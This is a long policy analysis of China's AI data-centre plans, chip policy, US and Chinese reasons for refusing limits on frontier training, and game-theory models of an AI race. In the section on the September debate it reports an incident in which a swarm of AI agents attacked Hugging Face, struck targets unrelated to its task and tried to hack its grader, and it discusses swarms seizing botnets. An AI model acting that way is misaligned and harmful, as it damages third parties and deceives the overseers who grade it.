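If these are 16-bit operations, as in the official total for 2025, the goal equals about 9.9 million H100-equivalents. The United States already had about 14.4 million at the end of 2025. Planners may have chosen a number they expect to beat. Jeremy Wallace, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says Chinese clean energy plans tend to underpromise. But the goal also fits what Chinese factories might supply. To reach it, China would have to add about 1.7 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly twice what Huawei will make in 2026.

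### The $295 billion plan and the larger totals

The figure of nearly $300 billion comes from Bloomberg's 9 June 2026 report, *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. People familiar with an early draft of the plan told Bloomberg that China would spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a network of data centres. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and government bonds and state investment funds would provide most of the money. China aims to link the sites by 2028, which is why some accounts give that year as the plan's completion date even though the spending would continue after it.

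The sum may not be new. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials projected the same investment, around 2 trillion yuan over five years, when they published guidelines on data infrastructure in January 2025. The match doesn't prove that the plans are the same, since two trillion is a round number and the two five-year periods may not coincide, but it is a good reason not to add the two figures together.

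Larger totals cover other things:

| Amount over five years | In dollars | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan | $295 billion | State-led data centres | People familiar with the draft, June 2026 |
| 3.8 trillion yuan | $566 billion | Information infrastructure, including mobile networks and broadband | Industry ministry, September 2026 |
| 4 trillion yuan | $589 billion | New direct investment in computing networks | Planning commission, July 2026 |
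| At least 5 trillion yuan | about $740 billion | The state-led data centres, faster communications and the power grid | People familiar with the draft, June 2026 |
| 25 trillion yuan | $3.7 trillion | All of the "Six Networks" | Projection, August 2026 |

The planning commission's 4 trillion yuan is the most useful figure for comparing China with the United States. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that the commission expects companies to provide most of it. The draft plan's 2 trillion yuan excludes private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Four trillion yuan is about $118 billion a year, a little over a sixth of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies will spend in 2026. Chinese data centres cost less to build, so the gap in what each country can build is somewhat smaller than the gap in spending. The industry ministry's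 total is lower than the commission's even though it includes mobile networks, so the two offices must define computing investment differently.

The Six Networks are a national construction programme for water, power grids, computing, communications, underground pipes and logistics. Caixin's *China's Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026) reports projected spending of 25 trillion yuan. Water accounts for more than 6 trillion, according to CGTN (2026), and pipes for about 5 trillion. The Henan government's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026) puts the power grid at 5 trillion or more. Computing makes up about 16 percent of the programme. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) puts the total at "$5 trillion", probably in Singapore dollars, since 25 trillion yuan is about 4.8 trillion Singapore dollars.

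### Who builds the data centres

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, drafts the national layout and has set up regular meetings with grid operators, telecoms companies and computing suppliers. The industry ministry sets capacity targets, and the finance ministry issues the government bonds. Provinces and cities compete for the sites by offering incentives.

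State telecoms companies would have to invest much more to carry out the draft plan, which would need an average of 200 billion yuan every six months. China Mobile invested 15.6 billion yuan in computing networks in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *中 '육장망(六張網)' 건설 본격화...관련 기업 수주·투자 활발* (2026). This was 71 percent more than a year earlier.

Private companies are building too. Jinko Power, an energy company, has announced plans to take part in a one-gigawatt computing centre in the Ningxia region costing 24.5 billion yuan (about $3.6 billion). By Epoch AI's estimate, the VNET campus in Ulanqab costs about ten times as much per megawatt. Jinko's figure therefore probably covers buildings and power but not chips, so announcements measured in gigawatts can overstate how much computing China will get.

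Some of the data centres that local governments built stand idle. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build them to meet official targets, often without regard for demand or the capacity of the local grid. Many state companies and agencies also keep their own computers instead of renting from large cloud companies. About 28 percent of Chinese organisations use cloud services, compared with 60 percent in the United States, so many small data centres compete for the same scarce chips.

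Leading developers, by contrast, have too little computing power. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting daily demand took up most of Alibaba's computing power, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). China can have both idle data centres and a shortage of computing power because a half-empty local site with a few old chips is of little use to Alibaba.

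The national computing network is meant to use idle chips. *又一万亿级投资周期开启！“算”出我国数字经济新底座* (陈, 2026), a report for state television, compares it to an electricity grid. A customer describes a job in ordinary language, and the system divides it into tasks and finds data centres with room for them. One part of the network links more than 30 centres with 200,000 graphics processors, including 60,000 Chinese-made AI chips in Zhengzhou. Use of these centres has supposedly risen from below 50 percent to full capacity. Full capacity is hard to believe as a long-run average, but even a smaller improvement would be very useful to a country short of chips.

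This kind of network helps spread AI more than it helps train a frontier model. A hospital or small company can send its jobs to whichever centre has room, but a large training run needs many thousands of chips in one place. The 200,000 processors are also fewer than half the number of chips at Colossus 2.

### Chinese chips first

Beijing wants the network to run mainly on Chinese chips, and the draft plan calls for local suppliers to provide at least 80 percent of the technology. *China Plans $300 Billion Data Center Blitz To Challenge U.S. Dominance* (Prior, 2026) reports that the government told data centres in August 2025 to buy at least half of their chips locally. By November it had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded projects, and sites less than 30 percent complete reportedly had to remove any they had installed.

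Companies that are free to choose have financial reasons to buy Chinese products. Charles Sun, another DigiChina contributor, describes a finance ministry proposal to treat domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when the government compares bids. A Chinese supplier could then charge 25 percent more than a foreign one and still tie. Some data centres with Chinese processors have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half, but this doesn't fully cover the chips' extra electricity use. Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same compute, so at half the price its electricity would still cost about 25 percent more.

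The policy and American export controls have both helped Chinese chipmakers take a large share of the market from Nvidia. Chinese chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026), while Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent before 2023.

China's government has also discouraged purchases that the US would allow. eWeek cites reports that Chinese officials urged some companies to pause orders of Nvidia's H200 and use Chinese chips instead. This fits the government's reluctance to let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

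### Does Beijing want general AI?

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee on 16 April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that makes factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices work better. They also put great weight on robots, where China can use its strength in manufacturing. In Chan's account, they are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

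Beijing's spending mostly supports Chan. The Wire China finds no sign of a large investment in AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. Chan does use that comparison, but for China's effort to make advanced chips at home. Secret military work wouldn't appear in public plans, though, so the absence of an AGI project from those plans is weaker evidence about the armed forces than about civilian ministries.

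The five-year plan does mention general AI, in half a sentence about "exploring pathways" towards it. Trivium China calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but CSET, in a study of Chinese research papers, traces the aim to the 2017 AI development plan. They disagree partly because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a tool with many uses that need not match human abilities. Readers argued over the translation in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose" and notes that the government's 2026 work report left the phrase out.

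Beijing has set a deadline and a percentage target for AI adoption but neither for general AI, and that difference matters more than how "general AI" is translated. Officials seem to want researchers to keep general AI open as an option without making national policy depend on it.

The leading Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence "the ultimate goal". The article goes too far in treating such statements, together with policy documents, as evidence that the party and state now consider general AI both attainable and necessary. Wu's statement shows what Alibaba wants, or what it wants investors to hear, and Chan accepts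 that Alibaba and DeepSeek talk about AGI.

Research papers are better evidence of serious work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). CSET examined Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI. The papers show that the state tolerates and often funds such research, but not that senior officials give it priority. They are also too old to reflect the rapid progress of 2026.

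In a study of the city of Wuhan, CSET argues that exposing AI to real-world problems helps China to develop general AI. If so, a factory robot programme could both spread the use of AI and help to develop general AI, and Beijing would not have to choose between these aims for some time.

China's armed forces have aims for AI beyond economic use. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI, drones and autonomous systems. Such weapons don't require AGI, but a military that depends on AI has reasons to want the best models available. Chan's description therefore fits the civilian ministries better than the armed forces.

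A harder problem for Chan's reading is that a government that wanted AGI but couldn't get the chips might also emphasise efficiency and practical uses. Chan lists limited compute and capital among the reasons for the Chinese approach, along with official priorities. But Beijing mostly declined the chance to ease the shortage with H200s, which would be odd if it thought the next two years would decide everything. It might still fear that Washington would cut off supplies once Chinese companies depended on them, but in a short race most governments would probably take the chips and accept that risk.

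The September 2026 agreement to use the term "super intelligence" changes little, because the White House uses it for AI in general. On the evidence so far, Chan is probably right about China's civilian government, though several leading Chinese companies do want AGI.

### If the two sides want different things

ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* points out that Americans who talk of a race assume China is racing towards AGI too. If Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely adopted, it could reach its 2030 targets with models that stay several months behind the best American ones. An American breakthrough would not by itself prevent that, and an American slowdown would not automatically lead the Chinese state to start a programme to overtake.

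Chinese companies might still overtake American developers that have stopped, even if Beijing doesn't share the companies' ambitions. Their best public model is about three months behind, but they would have to find the compute to overtake. At the conference where Lin spoke, Chinese researchers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years below 20 percent. Lin said that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much compute. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, was more hopeful, because Chinese companies have moved quickly to the front in other industries, such as electric cars.

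A difference over AGI would not end the rivalry either. Chorzempa finds similar language in the American AI Action Plan, which calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the Chinese five-year plan, which calls for winning "the strategic initiative". Each government wants its own chips, models and standards to spread around the world, and each would count the other's success as a loss. This competition over markets and influence can last for decades, with no end point at which a lead of a few months would be decisive.

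Each side's aims also affect which limits would hinder it most. If Beijing mainly wants adoption, a cap on the largest training runs would hinder it relatively little, but a cap on the total number of chips would hinder it much more, because hospitals and factories need chips to run models.

Washington can't safely assume that Beijing's aims will stay the same. The five-year plan includes AI agents only months after they became popular, which Trivium China sees as a sign of how fast Chinese policy can change. If officials came to believe that AI was about to improve itself rapidly, they could move money and chips towards frontier training within months, but making up for the shortage of advanced chips would take them much longer.

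### Strict rules on use, few on training

China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment, register its algorithms, and keep the model's answers within the state's limits on political speech. In the five-year plan, the government promises to strengthen registration and assessment, set up a system for managing risks throughout a model's life, and act against deepfakes and privacy breaches.

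Chinese regulators often wait for a problem to appear before they act. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in the DigiChina forum, calls this "trigger-based regulation" and says China has been similarly tolerant of generative AI. For some technologies, though, the state writes rules early so that companies can start. Local trials of driverless taxis have spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, while American regulators had allowed commercial services in only six cities when Zhang wrote in March 2026.

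Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier under these rules, and their researchers complain mainly about a lack of compute. This is evidence against the American argument that regulation in itself would make a country lose its place in AI. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of limiting development, because the 2023 measures exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, and neither the measures nor the five-year plan caps the size of a training run. A Chinese developer can therefore train as large a model as its chips allow, and most checks begin when it wants to release the model.

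## What security reasons do governments give for refusing limits?

Neither the United States nor China limits how large a model its developers may train. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies asked for something close to such a limit. President Trump turned them down within a day, and China's foreign ministry criticised the request the day after. Most of the two governments' stated reasons for refusing limits came up in the argument that followed, though officials had been giving some of them for years.

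### The September debate

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, as Mok recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026). Many people inside the companies already wanted to slow down. In July, 1,134 employees of AI developers had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

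Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. He was worried about AI's growing ability to build its own successors and about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

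He asked companies to give outside evaluators the access an employee has, so they can check safety commitments, report incidents and examine how a model is trained. Government supervisors already work inside banks in a similar way. He asked democracies to help their developers agree on safety standards and a slower pace, including by waiving antitrust law where it prevents such agreements. He wanted democratic governments to seek whatever coordination is possible with China and other authoritarian states, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify.

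Amodei also asked Washington to hold China back. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and mentions a crackdown on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips covers some of this. Amodei expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", and Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted that prediction against him.

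The slowdown depends on those measures. As Bauschard explains, Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, which would otherwise overtake them. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two before models reach critical capabilities. But with a lead of three to seven months, democracies acting alone could gain only about half a year. The rest would have to come from a wider lead or an agreement with China.

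Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. The companies that wanted to slow down were building most of the frontier models that the United States was supposed to use in its race with China.

Trump answered on 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland. Along with the line about whoever wins AI, he conceded that "we can put guardrails", but he blamed the alarm on "negative forces" predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day, on the phone with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference, he called the alarm a hoax. On 26 September, just after Xi's visit to Washington, he said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining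 US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the fullest case against the companies. According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that protect incumbents. He also argued that nobody was stopping the companies from slowing down and that they wanted the antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". Instead of a government approval process, he would rely on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

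Sacks is right that a waiver letting companies discuss how fast to develop models could also make it easier for them to agree on prices. But he told them they could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence, and an agreement between competitors to hold back a product could violate American antitrust law. A narrow waiver, with officials supervising the discussions, would allow such an agreement while guarding against price-fixing.

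The debate has since moved towards legislation. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a US law. One was a speed limit on self-improving AI, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). On 6 December, Amodei wrote that the American industry should not pause unless China did too. He called the chance of that "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) that the pause would also have to be verifiable.

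### Six American arguments

American officials have given at least six reasons for refusing limits. Several of these reasons apply to only some kinds of limits, so they are easier to judge with their premises written out.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | The first country to reach the most capable AI gains a lasting military and economic advantage. A country that slows down may not be first. | America must not slow down. | Unilateral restraint |
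| The rival | China will not stop because America does. If it promised to stop, it could cheat unseen. | Slowing down gives China the lead. | Unilateral restraint, and agreed limits if cheating is hard to detect |
| The leader's loss | A limit costs the country in front more than the one behind. America is in front. | America should refuse even an equal limit. | Both |
| Defence | Attackers and enemy forces will use strong AI. Defenders need AI at least as strong. | Limits leave the country exposed. | Both, but mainly unilateral restraint |
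| Outside control | Rivals or hostile international bodies would write and apply the rules. | America should stay out of them. | Agreed limits |
| No danger | The feared harms will not happen. Limits are costly. | Limits cost a lot and prevent nothing. | Both |

The first argument is that "whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called keeping the lead over China critical. Amodei agrees, writing that a Chinese lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself, since Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that the same systems will obey the states that own them. If they might not obey, being first could be worth much less than officials expect.

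Vice President JD Vance has been the most direct about competition with China. Asked about a pause in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025, he wondered whether China would pause too, and whether Americans would otherwise end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. This is an objection to the United States pausing alone. It applies to an agreement with China only if China could break it undetected, which depends on how well inspections work.

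Amodei accepts both of these arguments and still wants an agreement with Beijing. An official who believes them could consistently do the same.

The third argument is that a country in the lead should not accept limits, and it would hold even if China kept every promise. On 26 September Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was talking about cooperating with China on the technology, and a limit need not involve sharing any. But he also said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", and that objection does apply to a limit that binds both countries equally.

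### Cyber defence and the armed forces

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the military version of the defence argument in a January 2026 strategy memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend. The White House made the cyber version in its 2025 Action Plan, saying it wants the owners of power grids and other critical infrastructure to defend themselves with AI. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help someone exploit or repair it, so it matters a great deal who has the better model first.

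Whether a slowdown would hurt defenders depends on who else slows down. If defenders use the best closed models and attackers use open-weight ones, which are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, defenders have about half a year to find and repair a flaw before attackers can find it with similar tools. If only American developers stopped for three months, this head start would eventually shrink to three or four months. If the developers of open-weight models stopped too, attackers would need nine or ten months to catch up with today's closed models, and defenders could use those models the whole time. Protecting the defenders' head start is therefore a good reason to refuse a unilateral slowdown, but it is also a reason to accept a limit that both sides keep.

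Some attackers will steal or jailbreak a closed model rather than use an open-weight one. A limit on training would neither stop nor help them.

A cap on training lets defenders keep every model they already have, but a limit on use can take those models away. In June, a US government directive cut off access to Mythos 5 even for Anthropic's trusted partners. Officials then restored access for selected government organisations first, in effect making an exception to their own limit. Two governments could write similar exceptions into an agreement.

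Exceptions for the armed forces are harder to handle. A cap on frontier training would hardly affect drones, which have to run fairly small models on board. But planning and intelligence work can use the largest models, and the cap would restrict little if a government could train any model it liked by calling it military. A serious agreement would have to cover large military training runs, which the US and Chinese armed forces would both resist.

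Hegseth's trade-off also looks worse for weapons than for software. OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had given them, and a swarm that did the same would endanger the commander who launched it. The Pentagon acted on this worry in 2012, without waiting for China or Russia to do the same. It issued a directive requiring that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

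### Who would write the rules?

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control" over AI. The White House had explained its distrust of these bodies two months earlier in the Action Plan, complaining that many favoured burdensome rules and that Chinese companies had influenced some of them to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

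This argument has some merit. In a body where every country has one vote, the United States would have the same say over AI as a country with no AI industry. China has worked hard to win such votes. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and Xi has called for a framework for governing AI among developing countries, according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

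But governments can agree on limits without the kind of institution Kratsios objected to. Under the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites without supervision by a UN agency. The United States can also leave a treaty that no longer serves its interests, as it left that one in 2019. It has also set terms for international inspectors. Its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency lets them into civilian nuclear sites but excludes activities of direct national security significance.

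Staying away also has a disadvantage, because American companies that sell abroad have to follow foreign rules whether or not Washington helped write them. From 9 December 2026, for example, the European Union will treat software sold on its own as a product under strict liability, so a company can owe damages for a defect even if it was careful. The argument about outside control also doesn't apply to American legislation, since Congress could cap training runs without giving foreigners a say.

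### "It's a hoax"

"The robots are not going to be taking over the world," Trump said on 14 September. Sacks told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). They make two separate claims, that the forecasts are wrong and that the forecasters have something to gain.

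Sceptics can point to earlier warnings that came too soon. Campaigners called for a pause in 2023, but Amodei now thinks that a pause made little sense then, because the models could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. His new forecast is also difficult to test, because even if no swarm has taken over the internet by September 2027, he can still say that one could have.

Smaller versions of the feared harms have happened, though. OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. The June directive against Anthropic's models, which Garekar attributes to fears about their safeguards, is also hard to reconcile with the word "hoax".

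Officials also don't need to think a disaster likely in order to pay for preventing it. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a botnet that does $300 billion of damage, and that limits would halve the chance. They would then be worth

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 300 = 15 \text{ billion dollars}$$

The biggest American technology companies spend that much in about eight days. The botnet alone would therefore justify careful testing but probably not a costly slowdown. The case for a slowdown depends on worse harms. A safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at 10 percent, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). That is a personal judgement that nobody can check, but even if the true chance were a hundred times smaller, the expected loss would be about eight million lives. An official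 would have to be very sure to dismiss limits on these grounds, and Trump has given no evidence to justify that confidence.

Several critics accuse Anthropic of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, newly profitable and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing everyone down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, quoted in Global Times, thinks Amodei wants to protect his company from Chinese open-weight models. These are good reasons not to let Anthropic write the rules, and Karpf similarly asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Sacks uses the same suspicion to argue against an approval process, but companies would have more freedom without one.

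The critics give contradictory accounts of the motive. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks says the rules would entrench them. An orchestrated resignation would also be an odd way to help Anthropic, since Coxon accused the company of gambling with people's lives shortly before it went to investors. AI shares fell sharply on 14 September, after the executives called for regulation.

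Sacks does not quite deny the danger either. He warned the companies of "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, which makes sense only if such an attack is possible. He seems to think the courts can deal with it. They often can for ordinary harms, but a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, any further damage costs its owners nothing. Product liability also fits badly when a model does harm before anyone has bought it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to satisfy a grader, not a customer. And if fear of American lawsuits did slow developers down, Sacks's own remedy would be a form of unilateral restraint, because it would do little to slow Chinese companies that sell nothing in the United States.

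### Beijing's reasons

Chinese officials acknowledge that AI carries risks, and object mostly to the terms on which China would have to accept limits. At the September summit, Xi said that AI must always stay under human control, and the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. When reporters asked about Amodei's essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

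One reason is that limits set now would make China's disadvantage permanent. The premises are that China is behind, partly because of American controls, and that a limit would stop it from catching up. China's government declared in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative that all countries, whatever their size or strength, have equal rights to develop and use AI. Chinese diplomats have long reasoned this way about nuclear weapons. In 2020 Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly join American-Russian talks if the United States first reduced its warheads to China's much smaller number.

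How well this works for AI depends on what the agreement limits:

- If both countries stopped adding chips, the United States would keep its roughly sevenfold lead in compute, and China's complaint would be fair.
- If both let their compute grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio would also stay at seven to one, while the absolute gap widened every year.
- If neither could train a model above a fixed size, American developers would reach the ceiling first, and Chinese developers could then catch up with them.

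Trump has most reason to dislike the last kind of limit. Beijing says that limits favour the leader, while Trump says they favour the follower. Some limits do favour the leader and others the follower, so an agreement might combine the two kinds, for example by pairing a ceiling on training runs with separate limits on chips, though the bargaining would be hard.

Beijing also argues that the chip controls show American talk of safety to be a cover, because a country that wanted to work with China on making AI safe would not try to hold it back. The 2023 initiative opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Days before Amodei's essay, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, and China's commerce ministry replied that Washington was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook",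 a charge made easier by Amodei's statement that he wanted to widen America's lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like while Washington restricts China's access to compute.

The Cold War suggests that rivals can agree to limit weapons even while one restricts exports to the other. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union from 1949 until after it collapsed, and during those decades the two superpowers signed several agreements limiting nuclear weapons. Each wanted to avoid a war more than it wanted to settle the trade dispute. China is also turning away large numbers of H200s that Washington would allow, so its shortage of chips is partly its own choice. But Beijing does sometimes refuse to discuss limits because of other disputes. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because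 the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. It could well make relief from chip controls a condition for accepting limits on AI, and Washington could then offer that relief in exchange.

The last objection is that inspections would expose state secrets. This concern is more evident in China's laws and past negotiations than in its diplomats' statements about AI. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. During the 1990s talks on banning nuclear tests, China wanted on-site inspections to be difficult to order. The negotiators agreed that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection.

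American chip controls make this worry more reasonable. An inspector who counted the AI chips in Chinese data centres would find the smuggled ones and could learn from their serial numbers which dealers had sold them. Washington could use that information to close the smuggling routes. The inspector might also see how many usable chips SMIC was producing, which the company does not disclose. Unless an agreement relaxed the export controls or kept inspection records from the officials who enforce them, every honest inspection would reduce China's supply of chips.

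All three of Beijing's arguments are reasons to reject agreed limits. Only the first is also a reason for China not to slow down alone, because that would leave it further behind. None gives Beijing a reason to object if American companies slow down alone, and Guo did not object to that part of Amodei's proposal.

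## Does the logic of a race justify refusing limits?

A common defence of racing is that if one country doesn't build the most advanced AI, its rival will. Officials in Washington and Beijing can both make this argument. Whether it justifies refusing limits depends on how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, gives a way to test the argument.

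### A worked example

Suppose each government chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, to limit its AI development or to build as fast as it can. The payoffs below are invented, and the American one comes first in each cell.

| | China limits | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US limits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China limits AI infrastructure, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by building and 3 by limiting. If China builds, the United States gets 2 by building and 1 by limiting. Building is the better choice either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore build and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 by limiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post, describes the usual case for racing as an argument of this form and then disputes that argument.

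Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both governments prefer mutual limits to mutual building. The dilemma gives each government a good reason not to accept limits alone or rely on a promise, but also a reason to want a limit that neither side can break undetected.

The example so far leaves out the possibility that AI causes a disaster for both countries. Suppose a disaster would cost each side 20, and its chance is 10 percent if one country builds and 12 percent if both do. The second builder adds little because one uncontrolled system is enough to cause it. Subtracting the expected loss gives

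$$4 - 0.10 \times 20 = 2 \qquad 1 - 0.10 \times 20 = -1 \qquad 2 - 0.12 \times 20 = -0.4$$

| | China limits | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US limits | 3, 3 | -1, 2 |
| US builds | 2, -1 | -0.4, -0.4 |

Building alone now yields 2, less than the 3 from limiting together. Against a China that builds, though, building is still better for the United States, at -0.4 rather than -1. Each side does best by copying the other, so mutual limits and mutual building are both stable. This game is called a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on trust. If *p* is the chance that China limits, the United States should limit when

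$$3p - (1-p) > 2p - 0.4(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.375$$

Washington would not need to be certain of Chinese compliance. With these payoffs, a chance of 38 percent would be enough.

If the chances of disaster are 2 percent with one builder and 3 percent with two, building alone yields 3.6, limiting alone 0.6 and mutual building 1.4. Building is again the better reply to either choice, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It stops being one when a lone builder's chance of causing a disaster passes 5 percent. Two officials who agree about China can therefore disagree about limits because one puts the danger at 2 percent and the other at 10. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

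One sceptical government is enough to start a race. If Washington accepts the 2 percent figure and Beijing accepts the 10 percent figure, the United States builds regardless of what China does. China expects this and builds too, although it would have kept to a mutual limit.

A country that expects to win has a further reason to refuse limits. Suppose the United States gets a payoff of 3.5 and China gets 0.5 when both build. With no risk of disaster, the United States would prefer the race even to a perfectly verified limit worth 3. But a 12 percent chance of disaster lowers its expected payoff from the race to 1.1, and even a 3 percent chance lowers it to 2.9. In this example, a leader should refuse an equal limit only if they believe the chance of disaster is below 2.5 percent. Trump's claim that America should not slow down because it is ahead therefore depends heavily on his other claim,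 that the danger is a hoax.

### The security dilemma

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if everyone stays in position, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used the story to explain why states that only want to keep what they have may still arm against each other.

The United States and China face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw it as a threat. American chip controls have a similar effect. Washington wants protection from Chinese AI, but the controls give Beijing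 a strong reason to build a chip industry that Washington can't restrict.

According to Jervis, the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI clearly meets the second condition, since the same chips can run a model that repairs software and a model that breaks into it. The first condition is less certain. If defenders get the best models early enough to fix their systems, defending could be easier than attacking, and Jervis thought states could often tolerate each other's arms in that case.

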